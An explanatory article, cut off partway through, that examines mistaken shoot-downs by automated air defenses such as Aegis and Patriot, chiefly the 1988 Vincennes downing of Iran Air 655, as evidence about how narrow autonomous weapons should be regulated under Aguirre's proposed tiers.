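# Mistaken shoot-downs by automated air defenses as evidence about narrow autonomous weapons

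## How air defense weapons decide to fire, and what is argued from their mistakes

Air defense systems find aircraft and missiles in flight and shoot them down. The best known include the U.S. Navy's shipboard Aegis, the U.S. Army's truck-mounted Patriot and the Russian-made Tor. In all of them, software picks objects out of the radar returns and sorts them by type. In some, it can also launch missiles without an order from the crew. These tasks are automated mainly for speed, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to discuss what to do.

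These weapons have also destroyed friendly or civilian aircraft that a person or software misidentified as a threat. Such an event is a mistaken shoot-down. A U.S. cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries destroyed a British and an American jet in 2003, an Iranian missile operator shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and friendly fire destroyed aircraft over the Red Sea and Kuwait between 2024 and 2026. None of these incidents killed more than a few hundred people.

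Some proposals for regulating AI are more lenient towards systems with a narrow function, meaning a fixed, limited set of tasks, than towards general ones. Mistaken shoot-downs are relevant to these proposals because air defense weapons have a narrow function (they detect and shoot down objects in the air), some of them can fire by themselves, and their worst errors ended after one aircraft or a few. Whether the narrow function limited the losses depends on how such a weapon comes to fire and who could have stopped it.

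### From radar echo to missile

An engagement is the act of firing on a particular target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the steps leading to a Patriot engagement as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and other Army air defenses.

First, the radar detects something. The software then combines successive echoes that seem to come from one object into a track, which records the object's position, course, speed and assigned identity. The crew and the computer both then work from the track, so an error in it carries into every later step. Interference can even produce a track when no object is there, as happened to a Patriot unit in Iraq in 2003.

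Next the computer classifies the track by working out what sort of object would move that way. A ballistic missile falls steeply at several times the speed of sound. An airliner climbs slowly and then cruises level. An anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, heads for the radar itself. Patriot has to distinguish all of these, as well as drones and cruise missiles, in the lower part of the sky, where traffic is heavy and often ambiguous. Sorting by speed and flight path works well enough when objects move in typical ways, but a friendly jet descending towards a battery can briefly look rather like a missile aimed at it. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle" because they handle clear cases reliably but unusual ones badly. That leaves the unusual cases to the crew, who may not have the time or skill to resolve them.

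Classifying an object does not establish whose it is. The military calls this larger task combat identification, and the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* divides it into three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of craft it is; and what its operators intend to do. Crews normally rely on electronic methods where they can, because these are the quickest and most reliable. The most familiar is identification friend or foe (IFF), radio equipment that queries an aircraft and reads its coded reply.

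IFF is much better at confirming friends than at finding enemies. A correct military reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is very weak evidence that it is hostile. The aircraft's transponder may have failed, its crew may have loaded the wrong code or switched the transponder off, or the interrogating equipment may be faulty. Airliners carry civilian transponders, which cannot give the encrypted military reply. A crew that treats a missing reply as proof of hostility is wrongly assuming that any aircraft not known to be friendly is an enemy.

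Crews can also use flight paths to identify aircraft, because planners publish safe routes for friendly aircraft and one that keeps to such a route is more likely to be friendly. Someone can also go and look, but a missile battery that fires beyond visual range seldom has that option. Transponders don't report intent, so people have to infer it from context, such as a flight schedule, an intelligence warning, a radio call, or the fact that the enemy has no aircraft in the area. In Hawley's account of the cycle, people add this context, which the radar cannot measure, after it detects and classifies an aircraft.

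The decision to fire then depends on whether the track, as classified and identified, is a valid target under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. If it is, a launcher fires and the missile maneuvers towards the target. Patriot's PAC-3 missile switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys the target by hitting it. The seeker homes on whatever it finds in that part of the sky, which may not be the object the crew meant to hit.

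A Patriot operator can still abort the missile after launch. This safeguard has some value but is easy to overrate, because the flight is short and the operator is looking at the same display, with the same label on the track, that led to the launch. Without new information, the operator has no particular reason to abort.

Aegis and Tor divide the work between crew and machine differently, but any radar-guided missile defense has to detect, track, classify and identify an object before firing at it. A mistake at one step tends to carry over to the next.

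### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after a person authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires on targets that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. On paper, this is the only difference. In both modes, the machine detects and tracks targets and makes the first classification, while people can add outside information and abort the missile after launch.

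In practice, the modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator hesitates over a doubtful track, is looking at another screen, or doesn't understand what the system is doing, the aircraft survives in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system launches a missile if the track meets the criteria.

Hawley classes semi-automatic mode as "in-the-loop" control, in which people keep selected functions and make most of the decisions. Automatic mode falls under supervisory, or "on-the-loop", control, in which the machine runs the process while a person watches and may intervene. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, because it has few points at which an operator can adjust what the system is about to do, short of stopping it.

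Air defense weapons have an automatic mode because crews cannot keep up with some targets. The steps in a ballistic missile engagement are too many and too quick for a person to approve one by one, and a large salvo would overwhelm operators who tried. Hawley, who is otherwise pessimistic about automation in Patriot, accepts that these situations require it. But people are bad at supervising automated systems. Long uneventful stretches wear down their attention, and a person who has been watching and not acting needs time to understand a situation before stepping in. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the mode selected.

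Semi-automatic mode also has a weakness, though a less obvious one. The operator must approve the shot, but relies largely on what the machine displays. If the display labels a friendly jet as a missile, an operator who trusts the label will authorize the engagement in good faith. Some human authorizations therefore only repeat the computer's output and are not independent checks on it.

The Pentagon's categories depend on the same distinction between modes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose its targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition, quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and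 can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role and not on how sophisticated the technology is.

So one switch can move a Patriot battery from one category to the other without any change to its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes the more general point that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what it can do and partly on what its users let it do. It cites newer weapons such as Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, although its users have a person make the final call.

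### Who may order a shot

The person at the console does not necessarily have the right to fire. Commanders assign that right, called engagement authority, separately from the weapons. The U.S. Army's air and missile defense manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), gives it first to the joint force commander, who leads all the services in a theater of war and may delegate it. The joint force commander usually delegates it to an area air defense commander, normally the officer who also runs the air campaign. That commander can then pass it to regional and sector commanders.

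Army officers command the Patriot units, positioning them, training them and keeping them ready. But the area air defense commander controls when they fire, because their missiles fly through airspace that everyone else is using. A Patriot fire unit, a battery with its radar, control station and launchers, therefore answers to two lines of authority. A battalion headquarters coordinates several fire units. Army fire control officers work alongside whoever holds engagement authority, partly to speed up engagements and partly to prevent attacks on friendly aircraft.

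Commanders delegate the authority to fire closer to the launcher when time is short and keep it higher up when aircraft are hard to identify, but the two conditions often occur together. When an air battle intensifies, the U.S. Army allows commanders to delegate this authority as low as the leader of an Avenger team, the crew of a short-range missile vehicle. An air base commander who has been delegated the authority can defend the base with its own weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025). Where identification is difficult, the U.S. Air Force notes, the lowest level with authority may be a control and reporting center, a radar facility that manages a whole sector of airspace.

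Rules of engagement can also let a unit fire in self-defense on something that appears to be attacking it, without asking anyone higher up. Patriot crews had that freedom at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exception is sensible, since a crew under attack may have no time to ask. But it also means that a false classification can give a crew the authority to fire, for example if the computer labels a friendly jet as a missile homing on the battery's radar.

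Fratricide is the military term for a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Hawley uses it for the British Tornado and the U.S. Navy F-18 that Patriot batteries destroyed in 2003, when Britain and the United States were fighting on the same side. The term does not fit the Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 or the Ukrainian one shot down in 2020, because their passengers were civilians. The airliners account for most of the dead, so counting only fratricides badly underestimates the harm these weapons have done. The means of prevention also differ, because a military can load the right codes into its own jets and order them onto safe routes, but it cannot do this with a foreign airline's planes.

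### What Aguirre proposes for narrow systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives one of the clearer arguments for why a regulator might go easier on narrow AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Aguirre reads the initials of AGI (artificial general intelligence) as three separate properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at tasks). Aguirre argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that have all three to a high degree, because they could replace people outright and people might not be able to control them. On this account, a system that lacks one of these properties is easier to manage.

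Rules based on this idea need thresholds, and Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* provide them. A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex, consequential real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones to a significant degree. The language model GPT-4 meets this threshold, but a self-driving car does not. A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold does and GPT-4 does not.

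Two of the rules matter for air defense. Appendix C concerns liability. Developers and operators of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm it did even if no one could show they were at fault. The appendix lists several safe harbors, conditions under which ordinary fault-based liability returns. One is for "narrow" AI, which has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that it was specifically designed and trained to do. To qualify, the developer has to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, and have an agency or an accredited auditor approve it.

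Appendix D sorts systems into regulatory tiers. A system that is weak in all three properties is in tier 0 and faces no requirements. A system strong in one is in tier 1 and may need a safety case, depending on its risk and use. If a system is strong in two, it is in tier 2, and its developer must register with a national authority before training it. Before deployment, it needs independent audits and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. A system strong in all three is in tier 3 and faces much heavier requirements, including a shutdown mechanism nobody can remove. Tier 4 covers models above a set amount of computation, which Aguirre would prohibit until there is international agreement to lift the cap.

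The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) contains a companion version of the tiers that is stricter in places. Its tier 2 requires a quantitative guarantee modeled on nuclear power, where the operator must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. A similar standard for an air defense weapon would presumably require a figure for the chance of shooting down an airliner.

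Aguirre does not argue that narrow systems are safe. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre writes that systems combining two of the properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage". Aguirre adds that tools are not inherently safe either, since a chainsaw can kill its owner, though it is a different sort of problem from a pet tiger. The same chapter lists life-and-death decisions among the places where automation may be inappropriate. In a footnote to the main essay, Aguirre suggests that some especially risky uses should push even a narrow and passive system into a higher tier, and gives an expert virology AI as the example.

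Aguirre claims only that the serious harm narrow systems can do is of a kind societies already know how to govern. A self-driving car that is autonomous but narrow would still face the considerable regulation that already applies to it, but not the extra liability meant for AGI.

### Where an air defense weapon fits

Of these definitions, generality is the easiest to apply to a Patriot battery. The battery detects objects in the air and shoots them down, and it cannot learn to do anything else, so it is clearly weak in generality.

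The battery seems highly autonomous. In automatic mode it carries out the whole sequence from detection to launch, with serious consequences. In semi-automatic mode it waits for a person, but Aguirre's definition also covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous, and here that takes only the turn of a switch. The Pentagon looks instead at how the crew runs the weapon, so it reaches a different result. It is less clear whether the crew provides "significant human oversight". A crew that understands the system and is ready to halt it surely does, but a tired crew that assumes the computer is right may not, and an inspector can't tell from the hardware which kind of crew is on duty.

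Intelligence is harder to rate. The test is whether the system performs at expert level on the tasks it does best. Patriot is best at calculating an intercept in seconds, which no human expert could do by hand, so on this reading its intelligence is strong. But its mistakes come from identifying ambiguous tracks, not from calculating intercepts. The system is brittle at identification, and an informed person with time to think could do better. If identification is the task that counts, Patriot's intelligence is weak and the battery drops to tier 1.

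The older weapons may not even be AI. For Aguirre, the key property of AI is that it learns from data or experience, while an ordinary program follows instructions. Patriot's engagement logic predates its first deployment in 1984 and, as Hawley describes it, consists of fixed algorithms, so strictly speaking the weapon falls outside Aguirre's scheme. The comparison still has some force, because Aguirre says that narrow AI, like conventional software, is predictable in its scope and behavior even when its results are not. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. Similarly, a Patriot battery that destroys a friendly jet has picked the wrong target while doing the kind of thing it was designed to do.

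Tier 2 seems the best fit for a modern air defense weapon with an automatic mode, which is strong in autonomy, arguably strong in intelligence, and weak in generality. The weapon would need registration, audits and a safety case, and its developer could also apply for the narrow safe harbor from strict liability. The developer of an older weapon might not even need to argue that it is narrow, because the appendixes of Keep the Future Human offer another safe harbor to systems that use little computation, and claiming it requires only credible estimates. The tier 2 safety case must bound the risk of "major harm", but the table of tiers doesn't quantify that phrase, so it is unclear whether a few hundred deaths aboard an airliner would count.

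### Three explanations for the limited harm

Someone could defend lenient treatment of narrow systems by citing the air defense record. These weapons are lethal and some are highly autonomous, yet their errors never came near a catastrophe on the scale that worries Aguirre. The argument holds only if narrowness limited the harm, and at least two other factors could have done so.

The narrow-function explanation is that the harm stayed limited because the weapons could only shoot down objects in the air, so even a bad error could not cause other kinds of damage. The restricted-authority explanation is that commanders controlled who could fire, and people made the firing decisions or stepped in before further shots. The physical-limits explanation is that a battery's limited range and missile supply cap its damage potential (the harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before someone stops it),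 whatever its software or crew does.

These explanations could all be partly true, but they support different policies. If narrow function limited the damage, regulators have some reason to worry less about systems that can perform only one task. If restricted authority limited it, the same weapon would become more dangerous once its users let it decide when to fire, and a safe harbor for narrow systems would be based on the wrong feature. If limited range and missile stocks were responsible, the record gives little reason for confidence in a narrow system that has neither limit.

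## 1988: The cruiser USS Vincennes shoots down Iran Air 655

In April 1988 the U.S. Navy ordered the cruiser USS Vincennes to the Persian Gulf at a few days' notice. Iran and Iraq were at war and were both attacking merchant ships, and U.S. warships were escorting some tankers. Iran had set up launch sites for Silkworm anti-ship missiles around the Strait of Hormuz, and a missile fired from the shore there could reach a ship within seconds. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought an Aegis cruiser was the best U.S. defense against them. *The Fog of War* (Cox 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, reports that the head of the Navy, Admiral Carlisle Trost, objected to the deployment. No Aegis cruiser had operated in such confined waters before.

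The Navy valued Aegis because it could detect objects at long range, track many at once, react quickly and pass its tracks to other ships automatically. Crowe pointed out in an endorsement to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained a matter for human judgment. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. Aegis records its tracks and most of its operators' button presses on tape, so his team could compare the crew's memories with the system's measurements.

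### The lesson of USS Stark

The crew of Vincennes worked under rules shaped by an earlier disaster. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi warplane attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors (ADST, *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655*, 2014). An American radar plane had told Stark about the Iraqi fighter (Dotterway, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, 1992), but Stark's crew did not fire in time.

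The Pentagon then revised the rules of engagement. Commanders did not have to wait to be fired on before responding, and they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. Standing orders for the Gulf force were similar: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The rules still required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing on it, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent. A captain had to judge intent from how the aircraft moved and whether it answered the radio.

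Two other orders made that judgment harder. One required crews to label every track that came out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The other, issued in 1986, included a warning that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment. Flying normally could therefore do little to show crews that an airliner was not a threat.

### Seven minutes on 3 July

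Revolutionary Guard speedboats had been harassing merchant ships near the strait since the previous day. A helicopter from Vincennes went to watch them and reported at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time that one of the boats had fired on it. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats, and Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. According to Cox, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, gave permission to open fire without knowing where the cruiser was. The shooting began at 10:13.

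Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both Iran's air force and its airlines. Vincennes's radar picked up the aircraft at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up, and an operator gave it the standard "assumed enemy" label. Until the aircraft was shot down, its transponder sent the code 6760 in Mode III, the IFF mode that civilian and military aircraft share.

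A minute later, the sailor in charge of identification checked the list of airline departures. Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 9:50 but was running 27 minutes late, so the sailor concluded that this was a different aircraft. Cox adds that the room was dark and that Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones.

Vincennes first called the aircraft at 10:19, on the military distress frequency. The task force had told crews in a briefing not to expect airliners to answer there. The ship first called on the civilian distress frequency at 10:20. Fogarty's summary lists nine warnings and Cox lists ten, and none got a reply. The cruiser addressed an "unknown aircraft" by its course, speed and position, so a pilot who heard the call had to work out which aircraft the ship meant. Fogarty thought the pilot, who was climbing and talking to two control centers, probably was not listening to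 the distress frequency, although the United States had told airlines in 1987 to monitor it.

At 10:20, the identification sailor saw a reply on a small separate display with the code 1100 in Mode II, a military identification mode. The ship had intelligence that Iran's F-14 fighters used this code, and at least one F-14 had moved to Bandar Abbas the week before. The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit.

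The reply cannot have come from the airliner, which had no Mode II equipment. Fogarty attributed the error to the display, which showed replies from inside a "range gate", a band of distance that the operator had to move by hand. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol meanwhile moved toward the ship, but the gate stayed at the airport. Atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radio signals unusually far, so the sailor probably read the reply of a parked military aircraft. The main Aegis computer, which automatically matched IFF replies to tracks, never connected Mode II with the airliner.

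The label spread within a minute. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, William Rogers. The officer advising Rogers on the air battle reported an inbound F-14 to Less. Meanwhile, one of the cruiser's two guns had jammed with a shell in it. To keep the other gun pointed at the speedboats, the ship turned with full rudder at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

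At 10:21 Vincennes told Less that it would fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, unless it turned away. Less agreed and told the cruiser to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live feed of the radar picture and relied on what Vincennes reported, so his approval was not an independent check of the evidence. At about this time an officer in the control room jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

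The aircraft reached 20 miles at 10:22, and Rogers held fire. The crew had detected no fighter radar from it, and Rogers wanted some confirmation of that kind. Around then, several operators began to believe that it was descending towards the ship. In fact it climbed the whole way. Fogarty's team set the tape beside what crew members remembered:

| Distance from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude on the Aegis tape (feet) | What a crew member remembered |
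|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet, followed by a descent |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that it had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |

The most insistent reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out updates whenever the voice circuit was free and was yelling towards the end. The air-battle adviser told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, noted in the first endorsement that a quick look at the console directly in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude rising.

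Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time on the speedboats. He also had little time left to decide, because the cruiser's missile defenses became less effective inside 10 miles. Many of the reasons he later gave for firing were accurate. The aircraft had left an airfield that fighters used, was heading for the ships and was not answering radio calls. These facts also fitted an airliner on its normal route whose crew did not know about the gunfight below. The reports that the aircraft was transmitting an F-14 code and descending were false.

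Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two SM-2 missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and struck the airliner at 10:24:43. The plane was 8 miles away at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned airway. All 290 people aboard died.

### The number 4474

Fogarty could not explain to his superiors' satisfaction why the crew believed the aircraft was descending. Rogers had an explanation based on how ships number their tracks.

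Navy ships in the Gulf shared tracks over a radio data link called Link 11. Each ship took numbers from its own block, so an aircraft that two ships detected started out with two numbers. Aegis compared the tracks and merged duplicates. The tapes show that Vincennes had numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. They also show that Aegis matched the two at 10:18 and kept 4131, and that three minutes later a British destroyer, HMS Manchester, joined the link and transmitted 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast.

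Accounts of what Rogers did next rely on memory. Dotterway, an Air Force captain who interviewed Rogers for a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that Rogers asked for the status of 4474 when the aircraft reached the 20-mile point, unaware that its track number had changed. Someone answered that the track was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Operators could call up a track's details by rolling a cursor onto its symbol or typing its number, but typing 4474 would have brought up the wrong aircraft. The tape shows that somebody did select 4474 for five seconds during that minute, when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots.

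Cox treats the mix-up as established and says the answer correctly described an American jet descending towards its carrier, rather than the airliner. In his report, Fogarty denies that there was a "track crossover problem", because the link never carried another aircraft under the airliner's number. That seems right for 4131, but it does not answer a complaint about 4474. No recording of the captain's internal voice circuit exists to settle whether Rogers asked the question.

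The speeds that crew members remembered support Rogers's account. Aegis recorded the airliner at about 380 knots in its last two minutes, but crew members recalled 445 and 450 knots, much closer to the speed of the jet. Dotterway compared the recorded and remembered speeds statistically and concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought.

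The track number probably does not explain everything, because 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, and the reports of falling altitude continued until the launch. Fogarty also found that the altitudes reported on the captain's circuit were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, which is later than the exchange that Rogers remembered. Fogarty suggests a simpler explanation for the later reports, which is that the petty officer may have called out only the range, which was falling mile by mile, and listeners may have heard the figures as thousands of feet. Or the petty officer may have misread one number for the other. This explanation and the track-number one can both be true, since a crew that had just heard that the aircraft was descending would more readily believe it was still descending.

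### What USS Sides knew

Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, saw much the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. Sides had locked a fire-control radar onto the aircraft, which should alarm a fighter pilot, but the aircraft did not react. It emitted no fighter radar and was not going to pass close to Sides. Carlson also doubted that an F-14 could do much damage to a ship. Fogarty records Carlson's judgment as "non-threat", and Cox says that Carlson took the aircraft for a civilian airliner. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* emphasizes that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

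Two operators in Carlson's crew identified the track as a regular Iranian flight and remembered telling their tactical officer, who did not recall hearing it. Others in the control room were shouting about a commercial aircraft. Carlson noted the track's altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west.

None of this reached Vincennes, which had by then taken tactical control of Sides. According to Cox, Carlson didn't send his assessment because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture than his frigate did. Aegis did have accurate data on the airliner, but the Vincennes crew had stopped reading it correctly. The system's reputation thus helped keep Carlson from sending an assessment that could have corrected them.

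### Who pressed the buttons

Vincennes fired in what was effectively semi-automatic mode. The released report does not name the mode because censors removed the ship's weapons settings, but the tape of button presses leaves little doubt that several people had to act in turn to launch. The report mentions an automatic setting only for a close-in gun, whose crew was under a "hold fire" command.

Aegis detected the airliner, tracked it, merged the duplicate tracks and guided the missiles. People took every step that made the track a target. They labeled it an enemy, announced it as an F-14, chose and sent the warnings, and asked Less for permission to fire. Aboard the ship, only Rogers and the tactical action officer had the authority to release weapons.

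The firing procedure went badly. Starting at 10:22, the missile supervisor pressed the button to request a fire-control radar for the target more than 20 times. Each request failed because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorization. The coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for the post, kept pressing "assign" and "engage" while the console prompted for a choice of weapon, and pressed the right button, "Standard missile", three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The supervisor then got the radar, asked for and received spoken confirmation of the order, and pressed "firing authorize" at 10:24:19. The first missile left three seconds later.

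Rogers's air-battle adviser remembered the aircraft appearing to veer towards Montgomery after Rogers had ordered a fire-control radar onto it. But the requests had failed, and Vincennes had no such radar on the aircraft until after Rogers turned the key. The adviser thought the aircraft had turned in response to the radar, but the turn, if it happened at all, had nothing to do with it.

Aegis could also label some tracks as enemies automatically. The only such rule in the released text covered objects flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least three times the airliner's speed. This alone is not enough to tell whether a fully automatic Aegis would have fired.

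### The verdict on the crew and the machine

The first public account of the shoot-down repeated the crew's errors. Crowe told reporters that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted these claims with Fogarty's findings. The ship's message after the event gave a speed of 445 knots (about 510 miles per hour) and an altitude of 7,800 feet and falling. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

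Naval officers had worried for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, but Fogarty's inquiry blamed the operators. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the system had been his only source of information. A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist advised the inquiry. Drawing on their work, Fogarty suggested that the petty officer, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

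Fogarty nonetheless found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available. Crist had issued an administrative censure to one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice, according to the version of the report that the U.S. Department of Defense first released. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would face discipline, and that the Navy would change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests. Crowe mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner take off into a battle. According to Cox, some naval officers blamed Rogers for creating the crisis by chasing the speedboats so aggressively.

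The plan to change the displays is hard to reconcile with the claim that the equipment had worked. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, yet the large screens in front of the captain could not show it in real time. Officers had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare it with the previous number to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an airliner some 3 miles off the center could look as if it had left its route, and Rogers counted this against it. The IFF gate did not follow the selected track. The airliner's track number changed while the captain was busy with something else, and another aircraft soon had the old number.

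Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and finding a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted a display showing whether a track was ascending or descending, and some way for the captain to separate crucial information from the rest. These repairs are sensible, and they strongly suggest that the displays contributed to the errors. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since extended the argument into a general theory that traces military accidents to how software is developed.

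The case against the crew is still fairly strong. Several consoles displayed the correct altitude, and a glance at one of them would have shown that the reported descent was false. The crew of Sides drew a better conclusion with less capable equipment. Rogers had also put an experienced officer in the adviser's seat and left a less qualified one as coordinator, which in Crist's view removed a double check on the reports.

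Crowe played down the displays for a different reason. He thought neither false report was decisive, because even without the F-14 label, the track would have been an unidentified aircraft from Iran closing on a ship in combat, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, better screens might not have saved the airliner. But Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, and Fogarty remarked that Rogers might not have fired on the Aegis data alone. Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, for lack of confirmation, so it is at least plausible that a screen showing a steady climb would have led him to wait again.

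The official verdict is right about the radar and computers, which measured the airliner correctly throughout, but not about the displays and track numbering, which made both critical errors easy to make. The crew had the means to catch those errors but did not use them. A person had to approve the engagement at several points, and each approval relied on the same false reports.

### How the engagement ended

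The engagement ended because the missiles destroyed the target. Aegis registered a probable kill at 10:24:51, and the airliner fell into the sea. Nobody aboard Vincennes had intervened to stop the engagement, and the ship had not run out of missiles, since it had fired two and a cruiser of its class carries dozens. Twenty-five minutes later, Vincennes was still reporting that it had shot down an F-14.

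Rogers or the missile supervisor could have halted the sequence in the 17 seconds between the turn of the key and the launch. The missiles then flew for 21 seconds, during which switching off the ship's radar beam would probably have made them miss, because an SM-2 needs that beam on the target as it closes in. But everyone who could have taken these steps believed they were defending the ship against a fighter. The warning that might have changed their minds would have had to come from Sides, and earlier.

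As the missiles launched, an Iranian C-130 military transport took off from Bandar Abbas. An operator gave it the same "unknown, assumed enemy" label that the airliner had received, and two colleagues called up its details. Vincennes did not fire at it. Fogarty gives no reason, but the transport was still 42 miles away, farther than the airliner had been when Rogers first considered shooting. The label did not trigger a launch by itself, and firing on the transport would have required a new decision from the captain.

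## 1991 to April 2003: Patriot's automatic mode and the loss of two allied aircraft

Patriot's automatic mode can launch a missile without anyone pressing a button, whereas a launch from Vincennes took button presses by several people. Hawley, who worked on studies for Patriot's development from the late 1970s, once asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the mode's engagement rules had come from. The engineer said the designers had adapted them from Safeguard, a weapon meant for nuclear war and the first anti-ballistic missile system that the United States put into operation.

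Safeguard was built to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, and once its crew had permission to begin, the computer ran most of the battle. This was reasonable because friendly aircraft do not fly that high, and in a nuclear war a wasted interceptor would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, then gave it up under an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Patriot inherited this logic but works at much lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly.

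Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's usual mode. Hawley's early studies found it unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergency.

The U.S. Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) explains that crews chose the operating mode according to their unit's standing procedures. An officer and an enlisted soldier sat at two consoles in a truck-mounted shelter. They controlled up to eight launchers with four missiles each, so a full battery could fire 32 missiles before reloading.

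### What the Army learned from the Scuds

Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. The Army first used this ability in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraq's Scuds. Semi-automatic mode was too slow for these missiles, so crews switched to automatic.

The war made Patriot famous. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, predicted that historians would single it out as "the key" to the campaign, according to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to a history of the Army's part in the war. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional investigation put the number at no more than 4 of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

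Hawley takes no side on how many Scuds Patriot hit, but thinks the war left the Army complacent. Soldiers described close calls in which automatic mode had misclassified friendly aircraft. None ended in a mistaken shoot-down, and the Army kept using the mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known hazards of automating air defense and unsuccessfully urged Patriot's developers and trainers to be cautious. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

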